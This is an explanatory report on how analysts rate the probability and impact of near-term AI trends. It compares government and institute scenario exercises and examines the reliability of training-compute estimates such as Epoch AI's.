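# Rating the probability and impact of near-term AI trends, and citing the evidence

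## What is trend-based foresight, and what does a rated AI trend contain?

Trend-based foresight is the practice of judging how far changes that people can already measure will go, when, and with what consequences. An analyst takes a quantity that has risen or fallen for some years, looks for the forces behind it, and forecasts its level at a given date. Governments have long planned for ageing populations this way, because the people who will be pensioners in 2045 are already alive. In artificial intelligence (AI), the fast-growing quantities that analysts work from include the computation used to train a model, the scores that models reach on standard tests, and the number of firms that pay to use them. The work is for people who must decide before the outcome is known, such as a ministry drafting a rule that takes effect in two years or a university choosing what to teach.

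### The basic terms

*Global Megatrends and the Implications for our Futures* (Rostami-Tabar and Madden, 2026), a Cardiff University synthesis of ten earlier trend reports, describes a *trend* as something that began in the past, continues now and has enough momentum to carry on. Rating a trend also requires a way to measure it. The report's entry on "AI-Enabled Transformation" covers hospital diagnosis, productivity, algorithmic bias and military systems, so nobody could say whether it had come true. The share of firms in each sector that pay for an AI subscription is a narrower trend within that entry that could be rated. By early 2026 that share had passed 75% among technology firms but was far lower in construction and hospitality.

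A *driver* is a force that pushes a trend. For AI, Rostami-Tabar and Madden name growing computing capacity, plentiful data, better algorithms and heavy research spending. Drivers matter because a curve fitted to past data doesn't show why the data rose. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) warns that all extrapolation methods become unreliable once the forces behind the data change. Adam Gordon's *A DEFT Approach to Trend-Based Foresight* (2010) sorts the forces around a trend into drivers, enablers, friction and turners. For growth in training computation, investment would be a driver, the supply of advanced chips an enabler, slow connections to the power grid a source of friction, and a blockade of Taiwan, where much of the world's advanced chipmaking takes place, a turner.

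A *signal* is a single observation that may show a trend starting, speeding up or breaking. If one AI laboratory reported that software agents had doubled the pace of its research, that would be a signal. Calling it a trend would require repeated measurements, preferably including some by outsiders.

A *forecast* is a claim about the future that events can prove right or wrong. It may concern the invention of a technology, its timing, its performance or the speed at which it spreads. "There is a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 somebody will have published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 arithmetic operations" is an AI forecast, with a percentage invented for illustration. (The weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training; anyone who has them, and enough hardware, can run the model.)

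A *scenario* is a coherent account of one possible future, which planners use to test their plans. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, built a set of scenarios for advanced AI between August 2024 and April 2025. Its team wrote down nine yes-or-no conditions, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster and whether one developer leads its rivals by at least a year. These give 2^9, or 512, combinations. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten typical futures.

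### Scanning, forecasting and scenario planning

People confuse horizon scanning, forecasting and scenario planning because all three produce a list of things that might happen, but their practitioners promise different things.

Horizon scanning aims to reduce surprises by gathering and sorting information to find early signs of threats and opportunities that others have overlooked. Scanners usually leave decisions about how to respond to later stages. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland (2024), in *Scanning Horizons in Research, Policy and Practice*, distinguish exploratory scanning, which looks for the first signals of something new, from issue-centred scanning, which looks for further signals about an issue already identified. Their main example is an annual scan for nature conservation. About 25 experts each submit two to five issues, score all of them anonymously, investigate a shortlist,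 discuss it at a workshop and score again, and the top fifteen are published. Each score combines novelty, plausibility and potential impact, so an issue can rank high because it is new, and readers cannot tell from its rank how likely the experts thought it was.

Forecasters promise more, because they make statements that will turn out true or false, often with a probability. The National Research Council's committee preferred to judge forecasts by usefulness rather than accuracy. It considered a forecast successful if decisions based on it turn out better than they would have without it. This is hard to test, because nobody sees the decisions managers would otherwise have made. Probabilities can at least be checked over many cases, since about six in ten of the claims a forecaster rates at 60% should come true.

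Scenario planning is meant to help people prepare for the future. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007) argues that, because the future is uncertain, they should be ready for several plausible outcomes, not just the expected one. The Centre for Future Generations describes its own scenarios as "not predictive". It left out futures in which powerful models with public weights circulate without large-scale misuse, explaining that misuse concerns policymakers more, not that the harmless outcome was unlikely. The number of scenarios that include an outcome therefore doesn't show how probable it is.

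A rated trend belongs with forecasting because it contains a claim that can turn out to be wrong. It also draws on scanning, which supplies the signals that should prompt a new rating, and on scenario planning, which explores the combined effects of several trends.

### Where the method comes from

Much of the practice descends from the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation with close ties to the US Air Force. Daye (2018) dates the ideas behind RAND's Delphi survey to 1948. Theodore Gordon (2009), in *The Delphi Method*, explains that the survey addressed a problem with face-to-face meetings of experts, where the loudest may win and people dislike abandoning a stated view in front of their peers. Panellists in a Delphi survey therefore answer separately and anonymously. The organisers then show everyone the range of answers and the reasons for the extreme ones, and the panel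 answers again, over several rounds. Gordon and Olaf Helmer published the first such study in 1964, with 82 panellists and forecasts running to 2000 and beyond. Gordon lists organ transplants and automated translation among the hits, and controlled fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars among the misses. He calls this review cursory, and he was assessing his own study. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, which RAND itself published, judged conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Gordon himself says that a panel's results represent that panel's opinion and do not predict what another panel would answer.

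Gordon also devised trend impact analysis, which combines expert judgement with a fitted curve. Kim and Lee (2023), in *A Study on Trend Impact Analysis Based of Adaptive Neuro-Fuzzy Inference System*, describe its two steps. The analyst first fits a curve to the historical data as if nothing unexpected will happen. Experts then name events that could push the trend off that curve, and estimate each event's probability over time and its impact, meaning how large the deviation becomes at its peak, how long it takes to get there, and at what level it settles. A computer then simulates the events at random many times, and the spread of results gives a middle, an upper and a lower path. In Kim and Lee's example, a severe drought cuts the flow of water into a lake by 18.75% at worst, after two years, and by 10% in the long run, after six. These percentages apply only if a severe drought occurs,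 and the probability of one enters the calculation separately.

### The parts of a rated trend

A complete entry has seven parts. The example below continues the forecast about published weights, with invented ratings. It uses FLOP (floating-point operations), the usual unit for counting the arithmetic in a training run.

| Part | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A statement that somebody can later check | A developer publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP |
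| Timing | The date by which the claim should hold | By 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | The chance, from 0 to 100%, that the claim proves true by that date | 60% |
| Impact | The size of the consequences if it does, and for whom | High, for those who guard against misuse of AI |
| Confidence | How good the evidence behind the probability is | Medium: a long data series, but outsiders estimate many of the figures |
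| Evidence | The measurements and judgements used, with their sources and dates | Compute estimates for models with public weights, year by year |
| Event that would change the rating | Something observable that would send the analyst back to the entry | A major publisher of weights announces that it will keep its next model closed |

The claim needs the most careful drafting. The threshold of 10^27 FLOP comes from the Centre for Future Generations, which defined each of its conditions this way, with uneven success. An observer can check whether "at least 20 countries/regions", including the US, the EU and China, are bound by a common framework. But the definition of capable AI agents requires roughly human-level performance on all relevant tests, and people would disagree about which tests are relevant and how close to human level is close enough.

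Newcomers tend to confuse probability with confidence, since both express doubt. Suppose two claims each have a probability of 60%, but one rests on ten comparable past cases, six of which came true, and the other on a thousand, of which 600 did. If five more cases then arrive for each claim and all fail, a simple count lowers the first probability to 6 out of 15, or 40%, while the second is 600 out of 1,005, still almost 60%. The first rating had less evidence behind it from the start, but readers could only have known that from a separate statement of confidence. Someone betting once on a claim needs only the probability, but analysts revise their ratings, and a planner will want to know whether another month of research could change the number much.

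Theodore Gordon describes a conference-room voting device that gives each participant two knobs, one for the answer to a question, such as the probability of some development by 2020, and the other for confidence in that answer. The software gives less weight to people with low confidence, so a participant who is wrong but sure counts for more than one who is right but hesitant. It is safer to base confidence on the evidence than on the expert's feeling about it. The National Research Council's committee relays a checklist by the forecasters John and Lawrence Vanston for judging evidence. For statistics, it covers whether the data are current, complete and relevant, who produced them and what interest they had in the results, and how the data were gathered. For expert opinion, it covers whether the experts know the field, where they may be biased, and whether the panel is balanced.

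Rating impact invites a similar mistake. Analysts rate impact as if the development had already happened, because otherwise they count its probability twice. Suppose an event would cause a loss of 100 units and has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected loss is 10. A rater who thinks "serious, but it probably won't happen" and lowers the impact to 10 has already applied the probability. When a colleague multiplies by 10% again, the expected loss falls to 1, and an event that deserved attention is left off the list.

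### The quantities behind AI trends

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip runs. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks on which developers and outside testers score AI systems. For example, GAIA and WebArena, which the Centre for Future Generations uses in its definition of capable agents, test whether a system can carry out tasks of several steps.

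Quantities such as training compute tend to grow by multiplication, and the handiest summary of that growth is the *doubling time*, the time the quantity takes to double. If it starts at N₀ and doubles every T years, then after t years it stands at

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Suppose the largest training run uses 10^25 FLOP and the doubling time is six months. After one year the largest run is 4 times as big, after two years 16 times, after three years 64 times. On an ordinary chart the yearly steps grow from 3 to 12 to 48 units, and the early years flatten into the axis. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal multiples, so that the step from 1 to 4 is as tall as the step from 16 to 64. Taking logarithms of the formula shows why the curve turns into a line:

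log₁₀ N(t) = log₁₀ N₀ + (0.301/T) × t

The right-hand side is a starting value plus a constant times t, so it plots as a straight line. A shorter doubling time makes the line steeper, and a bend in the line means the growth rate has changed, a change that is hard to see on an ordinary chart.

The same arithmetic can estimate when a trend will reach a given level. Going from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP means multiplying by 100, which takes about 6.6 doublings. That is 3.3 years if each doubling takes six months, or five years if each takes nine. The doubling time can also be calculated from past data. Rostami-Tabar and Madden report that the number of transistors on a microprocessor rose from a few thousand in 1971 to tens of billions by 2023. This is an increase of roughly ten million times, or 23 doublings in 52 years, so each doubling took a little over two years. Benchmark scores do not grow exponentially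 for long, because a percentage stops at 100. They usually follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

The term "time horizon" has two uses in this report's sources. In foresight, it means how far ahead somebody is looking, or when a development is expected to arrive. Rostami-Tabar and Madden, for example, use a "time-horizon" that runs mostly to 2040. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the term for the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs. A METR time horizon of two hours therefore describes how difficult a task the model can do today, not a date or the time the model itself takes. Below, *timing* means the date and *task horizon* means METR's measure.

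## How have governments and institutes rated AI developments?

Organisations that rate AI developments either poll a large group of people or ask a small team to weigh the evidence. Others write scenarios for AI but decline to say how likely each one is. The results are hard to compare, partly because the organisers asked different questions and divided up the future differently.

### Polls

For Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024), the Canadian government's foresight centre drew up a list of 35 disruptions, meaning events or conditions that could change how people live and work. Staff collected them from published research, interviews, workshops and conversations with policymakers, and wrote each one in the present tense, as if it had already happened. About 500 people inside and outside the federal government then rated them. They gave one score from 1 to 5 for likelihood,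 another for the impact if the disruption occurred, and a number of years, from one to "10+", for when it could occur. For a subset of the disruptions, Policy Horizons Canada also asked which others would become more likely if one of them happened. These were the ten with the highest combined scores:

| Overall rank | Disruption | Rank for likelihood | Rank for impact | Average timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
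| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 8 | 3 years |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 2 | 2 | 7 years |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 7 | 5 | 6 years |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 9 | 7 | 4 years |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | Below 10 | 5 years |
| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 10 | Below 10 | 6 years |
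| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | Below 10 | 10 | 8 years |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 6 | Below 10 | 5 years |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | Below 10 | 3 | 6 years |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | Below 10 | 9 | 6 years |

AI ranked sixth on the combined list without standing out for either likelihood or impact. "World war breaks out" ranked first for impact and "People cannot afford to live on their own" ranked third for likelihood, but each fell outside the top ten on the other question and missed the combined list. AI's sixth place therefore means that respondents rated it fairly high on both questions, not that it is the sixth-gravest threat to Canada.

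The wording of the AI entry makes the rating hard to interpret. Policy Horizons described a world in which AI develops rapidly and becomes pervasive, society cannot keep up, and few people understand where and how others are using it. Some of this arguably came true well before 2030, the year that a six-year wait implies. The UK's Government Office for Science reported in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) that ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users by late 2025. People could argue indefinitely about whether society "cannot keep up". The entry also mentions AI-generated content that divides populations and AI that exploits weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These harms overlap with the entries ranked first and fourth, both above AI, and respondents who counted them there may have rated AI's impact lower.

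The staff did not fully trust the poll either, so they added eight "underanticipated" disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than the scores suggested. They reasoned that people sometimes judge a high-impact event improbable because it is too difficult to imagine or prepare for. Four of the eight, including world war and a civil war in the United States, had reached the top ten for likelihood or for impact but dropped out when Policy Horizons Canada combined the scores. AI was not among the eight, which the staff listed alphabetically without scores.

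An average of such ratings measures how likely or serious a development seems to the group that answered, not its probability. One person may give a 4 out of 5 to mean a 60% chance, and another to mean 90%. Because timing was a separate question, the likelihood score also has no deadline, so someone who gives a development a 20% chance within three years and a 90% chance within twenty has no obvious score to choose.

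Averages also hide disagreement. If 250 people answer 1 and 250 answer 5, the average is 3, the same as if all 500 had answered 3, but a planner would want to know which had happened. Averaging can cancel errors that people make independently, but not a mistake that most of them share, perhaps because they read the same news in the same year. A plain average gives AI specialists and people who have barely thought about AI the same weight on the AI question.

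Averaging distorts estimates of timing the most. If half the respondents expect a disruption in two years and half in ten, the average is six, which nobody chose. Policy Horizons Canada reports that respondents expected none of the 35 disruptions within the next two years and none ten or more years away. Averages on a scale from one to ten-plus years would tend to fall between those extremes whatever respondents believed about individual disruptions, since an average of two requires almost everyone to choose the first year or two. The finding therefore doesn't show that Canada would have no disruptions in the next two years.

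The World Economic Forum runs a larger poll, of more than 1,300 experts, for its annual *Global Risks Report*. In the 2026 edition, they ranked "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten, the largest rise of any risk. They ranked misinformation and disinformation, which AI can make cheaper to produce, second over two years. The Forum asks about severity but not separately about likelihood, so the two-year ranking doesn't show whether respondents thought serious harm from AI was unlikely before 2028 or thought harm was likely but would be mild.

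### Judgement by a small team

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI*, which a German institute first issued in March 2026 and reviewed on 6 August, comes closer than either poll to the seven parts of a rated trend. Its authors describe three possible speeds of AI progress over 36 months and give each a probability:

- Plateau, 5%: AI improves only marginally, and most change comes from people adopting what already exists.
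- Continued Pace, 50%: AI improves about as fast as in recent years, and agents handle multi-step work under moderate supervision.
- Accelerated Pace, 45%: gains compound, partly because AI contributes to AI research, and very powerful systems become possible within the period.

The team distinguishes its three "projections" by speed alone and counts regulation, adoption and public reaction as consequences. This lets the team treat the projections as mutually exclusive and as covering every possibility, so their percentages can add up to 100.

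The team chose to watch only drivers that are highly uncertain within 36 months, make a real difference to the speed of progress, and produce signals that outsiders can observe. Four met these criteria: new architectures and training methods, agent autonomy, automation of AI research and software engineering, and robotics. The team left out regulation and the health of open-source AI because, in its view, they affect deployment more than the speed of progress. It also left out data centre construction, which takes two to four years from decision to operation, so decisions already made will determine most of what opens before 2029.

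Excluding computing power as a driver is the most debatable of these choices, because the team still used it as evidence. One of its reasons for rating a plateau at only 5% is the more than $600 billion of investment planned for 2026. Companies also may not receive all the computing power they have ordered. In both of the Government Office for Science's slow scenarios, progress slows after 2028 at least partly because computing power runs short, in one of them after a geopolitical conflict disrupts supply chains. The appliedAI team does partly account for computing power by listing a conflict over chips among the events that would make it reconsider.

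To support the 45%, the appliedAI Institute cites sharp rises on benchmarks, several new ideas for model architectures, predictions by people who run AI laboratories, and reports that AI writes about 90% of the code at Anthropic. It calls Continued Pace the most conservative extrapolation of current trends. These are reasons to take acceleration seriously, but a reader could accept all of them and still settle on 30% or 60%. The laboratory heads also benefit if investors and recruits believe them. The institute says its point estimates are a decision aid, not precise forecasts. It states its confidence in many of the individual signals, from low-medium to high, but not in the three headline percentages.

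It would also be hard to say in 2029 which projection had come true. The team's rule is that one of the three will most closely describe what happened, but the evidence could easily be mixed, with agents working unsupervised for days while humanoid robots remain rare. Some of the thresholds don't help settle this. One sign of a plateau is that scores on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of unfamiliar reasoning puzzles, stay below 50%, but the team itself already reports a best score of 84.6%.

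The institute has published a list of events that would lead it to review its probabilities, which is unusual and useful. After a "breakthrough trigger", staff have two weeks to review the evidence, and they publish an explanation if a probability moves by more than five percentage points. The probability of a plateau, which is 5%, could therefore fall to zero without requiring an explanation. Five of the eight triggers on the institute's website would raise the probability of acceleration, two would raise that of a plateau, and the effect of the last depends on circumstances. The imbalance may be hard to avoid, because a plateau would consist mostly of months without remarkable events, which a list of events is poorly suited to detect.

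Other triggers also have problems. One is several laboratories reporting that AI writes most of their code. The appliedAI Institute's own evidence includes a press report that this was already true at Anthropic and OpenAI, so the trigger had arguably been met before the institute set it. Another is a task horizon above 24 hours on METR's measure, but METR warned in May 2026, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

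The team rated impact separately for each projection, in ten areas such as work, public finance, health and education. It expects displacement of entry-level jobs to be "meaningful" if progress plateaus, intensify if progress continues, and become severe if progress accelerates. Each description assumes its projection has happened, which avoids counting the probability twice.

Probabilities come back in when the team recommends what governments should do. The appliedAI Institute lists 33 measures on its website and tags 20 of them "no regret", meaning worth doing at any speed of progress. Examples are a study of which jobs are exposed to AI and new forms of school assessment. Eight more have the tag "conditional (95%)" because they would be needed if progress continues or accelerates, and the two probabilities add up to 95%. They include defences against cyberattacks by AI agents. The last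 five, such as emergency revenue plans in case taxes on wages fall quickly, matter only under acceleration and are marked 45%. (The white paper version counts 19 no-regret and 12 conditional measures.)

The sorting is easy to explain to a minister, but the label "no regret" is too strong. The 20 measures include publicly funded research into new AI architectures and government contracts for European start-ups. Either might do some good however fast AI develops and still be a worse use of the money than something else. The distinction between the tags is also unclear. Mandatory monitoring of AI capabilities is tagged no-regret, while a European early warning system, which would also monitor AI capabilities, is tagged conditional.

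Gartner, an American technology consultancy, publishes the best-known ratings of this type. Its analysts place each technology on the Hype Cycle, a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises gently to a "plateau of productivity". They also estimate how long the technology will take to reach the plateau, in bands such as two to five years. In the 2025 chart for AI, they put AI agents at the peak and generative AI in the trough.

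People who have checked Gartner's hype cycle against the company's own records have mostly found that it fits poorly. Dedehayir and Steinert, in *The hype cycle model* (2016), found inconsistencies between Gartner's reports and the model. Michael Mullany, an investor, reviewed many years of charts for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016) and found that few technologies passed through the stages in order and that dozens appeared only once. A technology's place on the curve is better evidence of how people were talking about it that year than of when it will mature.

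### Scenarios without probabilities

Two public bodies published AI scenarios for 2030 in the first half of 2026, and both refused to rate them. For the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four:

- Progress Stalls: AI stays roughly at its late-2025 level. It quickly does tasks that take people hours, but with frequent errors and a lot of human help.
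- Progress Slows: AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days.
- Progress Continues: AI does many professional tasks on a computer that might take a person a month.
- Progress Accelerates: AI matches or surpasses people in cognitive tasks, though its robots still mostly lag behind human workers.

The OECD team used literature, expert advice and trend data up to October 2025, and it gives evidence for and against its scenarios. In favour of acceleration, software developers already use AI widely, and AI systems have improved some of the algorithms used to build AI. Against it, a randomised trial found that AI coding assistants did not make expert engineers more productive in their own area of expertise, although other studies did find gains. The team concludes that the evidence is too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and it assigns no probabilities.

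Hobbs and colleagues interviewed nine experts, eight at universities and one at the UK's AI Security Institute. The experts expected performance in 2030 to be in line with the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios, though all thought a wide range possible. Some thought a halt plausible, and others thought superintelligence plausible. They gave no percentages, but their answers amount to a rough rating of the four scenarios, with the two middle ones most likely.

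The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence, identified six "critical uncertainties", meaning very important factors that could go either way: the capability of AI, access to it, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries. It defined a scale from 1 to 5 for each. The scores describe conditions in hypothetical scenarios and are not survey ratings. In the Slow Burn scenario, capability scores 1 and security 4, and even a 1 for capability means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026.

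The office first used the method in 2023, with five uncertainties and advice from more than 70 experts. Combining the two extremes of each uncertainty gave 32 scenarios. The team removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they thought most diverse and informative. For 2026 the office separated jobs from adoption, rewrote every scenario and added a more hopeful one, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities. Scenarios were not selected for likelihood at any stage, and the office says that estimating it was outside the scope of the work.

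Lining up the three exercises by speed of progress shows that they don't divide the future at the same points:

| Speed of progress | appliedAI Institute, to 2029 | Hobbs and colleagues, to 2030 | Government Office for Science, to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost stops | Plateau (5%) | Progress Stalls | No scenario |
| Continues, but clearly slower | No separate projection | Progress Slows | Slow Burn; Open Frontier |
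| Continues at about the recent rate | Continued Pace (50%) | Progress Continues | Augmented Growth; Transformation Economy |
| Speeds up | Accelerated Pace (45%) | Progress Accelerates | Take-Off |

The appliedAI scheme has no projection for a clear but moderate slowdown (the gap in the second row), which is one of the two outcomes the OECD's experts expected by 2030. Such a slowdown would have to count as either a plateau or continued pace. With a fourth projection for it, the 5% and the 50% might look quite different even if nobody had changed their mind about AI. The OECD's experts also seem less inclined to expect acceleration than appliedAI's 45% suggests. This may be partly because they spoke before the benchmark results of early 2026, and partly because the appliedAI team relied more on the heads of AI companies.

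### Should scenarios have probabilities?

The main argument for numerical probabilities is that some decisions depend on them. Suppose an emergency plan for displaced workers costs €10 million to prepare and would save €50 million if AI progress accelerates, but nothing otherwise. The expected saving is €22.5 million at a 45% probability, which justifies the plan, but only €7.5 million at 15%, which does not. The break-even point is 20%, so a ministry can use a very rough estimate as long as it knows whether the probability is above or below that. Measures that help in every scenario need no such estimate, which is why 20 of appliedAI's 33 recommendations would still apply if its percentages changed.

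Using numbers also makes disagreements visible. Two advisers who both call acceleration "plausible" may have 5% and 50% in mind and never find out. If a set of scenarios has no probabilities, readers will supply their own, perhaps treating the scenarios as equally likely or taking the middle one as the forecast.

The Government Office for Science describes AI as a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know even the range of possible outcomes. It goes too far in claiming that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve this uncertainty. The office rewrote its own scenarios after three years because of new evidence, so data evidently do reduce the uncertainty, and a probability only has to express how much is left. A stronger objection is that a figure such as 45% looks more solid than the judgement behind it, since the OECD's experts had low confidence in their own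 predictions.

A more technical objection is that many scenarios are not suited to being given probabilities. The Government Office for Science says that its five scenarios can overlap and that the world could move from one to another, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%. The scenarios also leave out any action by the UK government, so each probability would be for a future in which that government does nothing. Hobbs and colleagues say that their four scenarios don't cover every plausible future. Adding detail also lowers a scenario's probability. If a scenario has six independent features and each has a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all six do is about 12%. A detailed scenario will therefore nearly always look improbable, and probability ratings will favour vague scenarios even when they are less useful.

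Another worry is that departments may stop planning for a scenario if they see 5% beside it, even though the scenario was meant to make people think about something they would rather ignore. To address this, appliedAI presents its plateau scenario as a minimum, meaning that any action governments need to take in that case is also needed in the others.

The Government Office for Science intends its scenarios mainly for stress-testing, which works without probabilities. A policy team checks whether its plan would survive each scenario. But if the plan fails in Take-Off, where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and would be expensive to repair, someone must decide whether the repair is worth the money. That decision involves a guess, even if unwritten, about how likely Take-Off is.

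The office's findings contain guesses of this kind. It expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, but in its Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the frontier by then. This suggests that the office thinks Open Frontier is less likely than its other scenarios, at least in that respect.

The dispute is smaller when a team rates a single claim. "By the end of 2030, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks" still needs a test that people would accept, but it has a date and doesn't specify how events unfold. A team could give that claim a probability and revise it every few months without giving one to the Take-Off story.

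## Which sources can be trusted on compute, training data, spending and price?

Most forecasts about AI in 2030 start from how fast developers are adding chips, data and money. Developers know these figures but have been publishing fewer of them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies revealed least about their training data, their training compute and how people use their models. Part of the fall may come from the method, since the team rewrote many indicators and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI. But at least one company did disclose less. AI21 Labs, which still scored well above average, reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025.

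Outsiders therefore estimate many of the numbers that forecasters use. The quality of an estimate depends on how much the developer disclosed, so one figure in a database can be much more reliable than another.

### Training compute

The main public source on compute is Epoch AI's *AI models*, a free database of more than 3,500 models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, runs an automated search for new models every week and tries to add major ones within two weeks of release.

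Some developers publish a model's training compute, and Epoch's staff then copy the figure. For the rest, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database's methods, they mainly use one of two calculations. The first multiplies the hardware by the time it ran:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of one chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips spend part of a training run waiting for data from memory or from one another, so large runs typically reach 30–50%.

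ImageGPT, an image-generating model from OpenAI, shows how this works. OpenAI reported that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, the work one V100 chip would do in 2,500 days. The V100, made by Nvidia, has a peak speed of 125 trillion operations per second when it works with 16-bit numbers. OpenAI gave neither the number format nor the utilisation, so Epoch's staff assumed 16 bits and 30%. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is

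2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

At 50% utilisation the result would be two-thirds higher. Good utilisation figures are rare. Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models when it broke the growth of training compute down into its causes.

The second calculation counts the operations that the model and its data imply. For most language models the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens in the dataset × passes over the data

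The parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a piece of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, or six in all. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on one pass through 10 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Epoch's staff prefer this method when they have the details, because it requires no guess about utilisation.

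Developers of many of the largest closed models disclose too few details for either calculation. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive models. Analysts can instead estimate compute from benchmark scores. They fit a curve relating scores to compute for models whose compute they know, then read off the compute that would explain the new model's scores. This works badly when a developer finds a way to raise scores without more compute. The estimates also assume a relationship between compute and scores, so using them to study that relationship is circular, and Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude them from such studies.

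Each entry in the database carries one of three confidence labels, which stand for 90% intervals. The last column below converts the possible error into time, for a quantity that grows fivefold a year:

| Label | Accurate within a factor of | Typical evidence | Equivalent error in timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 | The developer reports the figure, or nearly all the inputs to the calculation | 8 months |
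| Likely | 10 | An important detail, such as the number format, is ambiguous | 17 months |
| Speculative | 31 | Plausible ranges for unreported hardware and training time | 26 months |

GPT-4's estimate has the "Speculative" label because it relies on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time. Errors of this size matter most for claims with a threshold, such as the earlier one about published weights and 10^27 FLOP. A "Likely" estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP is compatible with anything from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27. Whoever drafts such a claim should say in advance whose estimate will be used to judge it.

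A growth rate is more reliable than most of the individual entries behind it, because errors in different directions partly cancel over many models. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the largest of their time, has grown five times a year since 2020 (90% interval four to six), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives 4.4 times a year since 2010 for a wider set of notable models. Both rates can be right because they cover different periods and models, but after five years they differ by a factor of almost two, so a citation should state the period and the set of models. The fivefold figure also fits Epoch's other measurements. Training costs have risen 3.5 times a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 1.49 times as much performance each year since 2023, which together imply that compute grows about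 5.2 times a year.

The record is weakest for the most recent models. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If training compute had kept growing fivefold a year, the largest run one year after Grok 4 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. Growth may have slowed, or there may have been larger runs that outsiders could not estimate. Epoch AI warns that even well below the frontier, it counts only models whose compute it can estimate, and that the true number above 10^23 FLOP could easily be four times higher than its projections.

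Two publications can rely on the same estimates. Stanford HAI takes its figures on training compute, chips and global computing capacity from Epoch AI, so citing both doesn't provide independent evidence for those figures.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

The best-known break in the pattern is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 and which probably used less training compute than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) calls this "very likely", though the exact amounts are uncertain. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calculates that under the old pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP for the first phase of training alone.

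The explanation is how developers divide compute between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, a model learns from a very large collection of general data, mostly text. In post-training, developers refine it, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until about September 2024, most language models used roughly 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. Researchers then found techniques, now used in "reasoning" models, that made additional post-training far more productive. Epoch roughly estimates that a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold and still reach the same performance. In its example, a developer could now spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training to match a model that used $200 million and $2 million.

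OpenAI could in theory have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch's staff think it lacked the time, because post-training a large model takes many experiments and specially prepared data, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Their explanation is plausible, but they are outsiders, and OpenAI has not published the compute figures that would confirm or refute it.

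The finding covers only the final training run. OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development, which includes experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall. These figures come from press reports about OpenAI's finances and are uncertain too.

Anyone who cites the fivefold yearly growth rate should say that it describes the models trained with the most compute, which are not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times GPT-4's compute, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have reached about 56 times.

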